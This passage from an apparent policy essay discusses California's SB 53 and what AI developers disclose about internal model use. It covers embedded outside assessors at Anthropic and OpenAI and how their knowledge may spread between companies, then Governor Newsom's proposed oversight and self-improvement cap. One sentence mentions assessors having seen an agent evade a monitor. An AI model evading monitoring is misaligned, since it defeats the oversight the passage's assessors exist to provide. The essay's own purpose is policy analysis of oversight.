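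SB 53 would not have forced the company to publish this material, because it lets developers redact trade secrets and information whose release could harm their security. Developers must describe what they redact, give a reason where they can, and keep the full text for five years. Public reports are therefore unlikely to reveal much sensitive information. The summaries of risks from internal use that developers send to the state could contain more, but rivals don't normally see them.

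*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) considers the benefits and risks of disclosing four kinds of information about models that companies use internally: their capabilities, use, safeguards and governance. The risk of helping rivals probably varies widely among these categories. A description of how a company uses its models could show rivals how to automate research, whereas a description of who can stop an experiment would mostly help them run experiments more safely.

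Published frameworks already make some safety knowledge easy to copy. In Stelling and colleagues' scoring, the median company could triple its score by adopting practices that other companies describe publicly. A regulator that wants to spread safety knowledge but not capability could therefore require companies to publish details of their governance and safeguards, but keep evidence about research productivity confidential.

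### Assessors inside the companies

Some outside evaluators now have access to information that the public doesn't. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them with the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. These organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

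These arrangements are voluntary, although they may help the companies show under the European Code that they take outside evaluation seriously. Unlike a bank's examiners, the assessors cannot order changes, and a company could presumably end the arrangement.

Assessors could affect capability at the company they inspect, because the company can use findings about unreliable agents to decide what to fix. They could also affect capability at other companies. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Even if its staff never disclose a secret, someone who has seen an agent evade a monitor at one company will know to test for the same evasion at the next. Most of that experience concerns safety, but an assessor who studies how AI speeds up research will also learn which ways of organising the work succeed. Using separate teams for each company would limit how much knowledge passes between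 them, but the inspectors would be less experienced.

Goodfire raises a different problem, because what it learns from inspecting a frontier model's internals could improve the interpretability tools it sells to other customers, even if it never shares OpenAI's data. It would also have a commercial interest in the success of its inspection methods.

People also carry knowledge between these organisations when they change jobs. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to carrying out laws like SB 53, lists where its contributors work now. One writer has moved to Anthropic, another has moved to the Californian office that receives incident reports, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI. Such moves help supply a new field of regulation with experts, and they make it hard to keep knowledge within one company.

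Singer and colleagues see SB 53 as a way for the state to gather evidence for later policy by trusting developers to design their own safety practices and then verifying their claims. They think California still needs better evaluators and fuller information about serious incidents. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also considers mandated transparency the right starting point, because detailed rules can't keep up with the technology. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) had already objected that transparency alone isn't enough.

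California may soon go further. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* that on 18 November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom proposed mandatory third-party oversight, baseline safety standards, emergency powers to shut down AI, and a cap on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself or its successors. Baseline standards would leave developers less room to reduce their duties by rewriting their frameworks, so the standards would probably lead to more additional investment than SB 53 has. The cap would restrict the process to which METR attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration. Depending on where California set it, the cap could slow a developer far more than better logs or tests would plausibly help.
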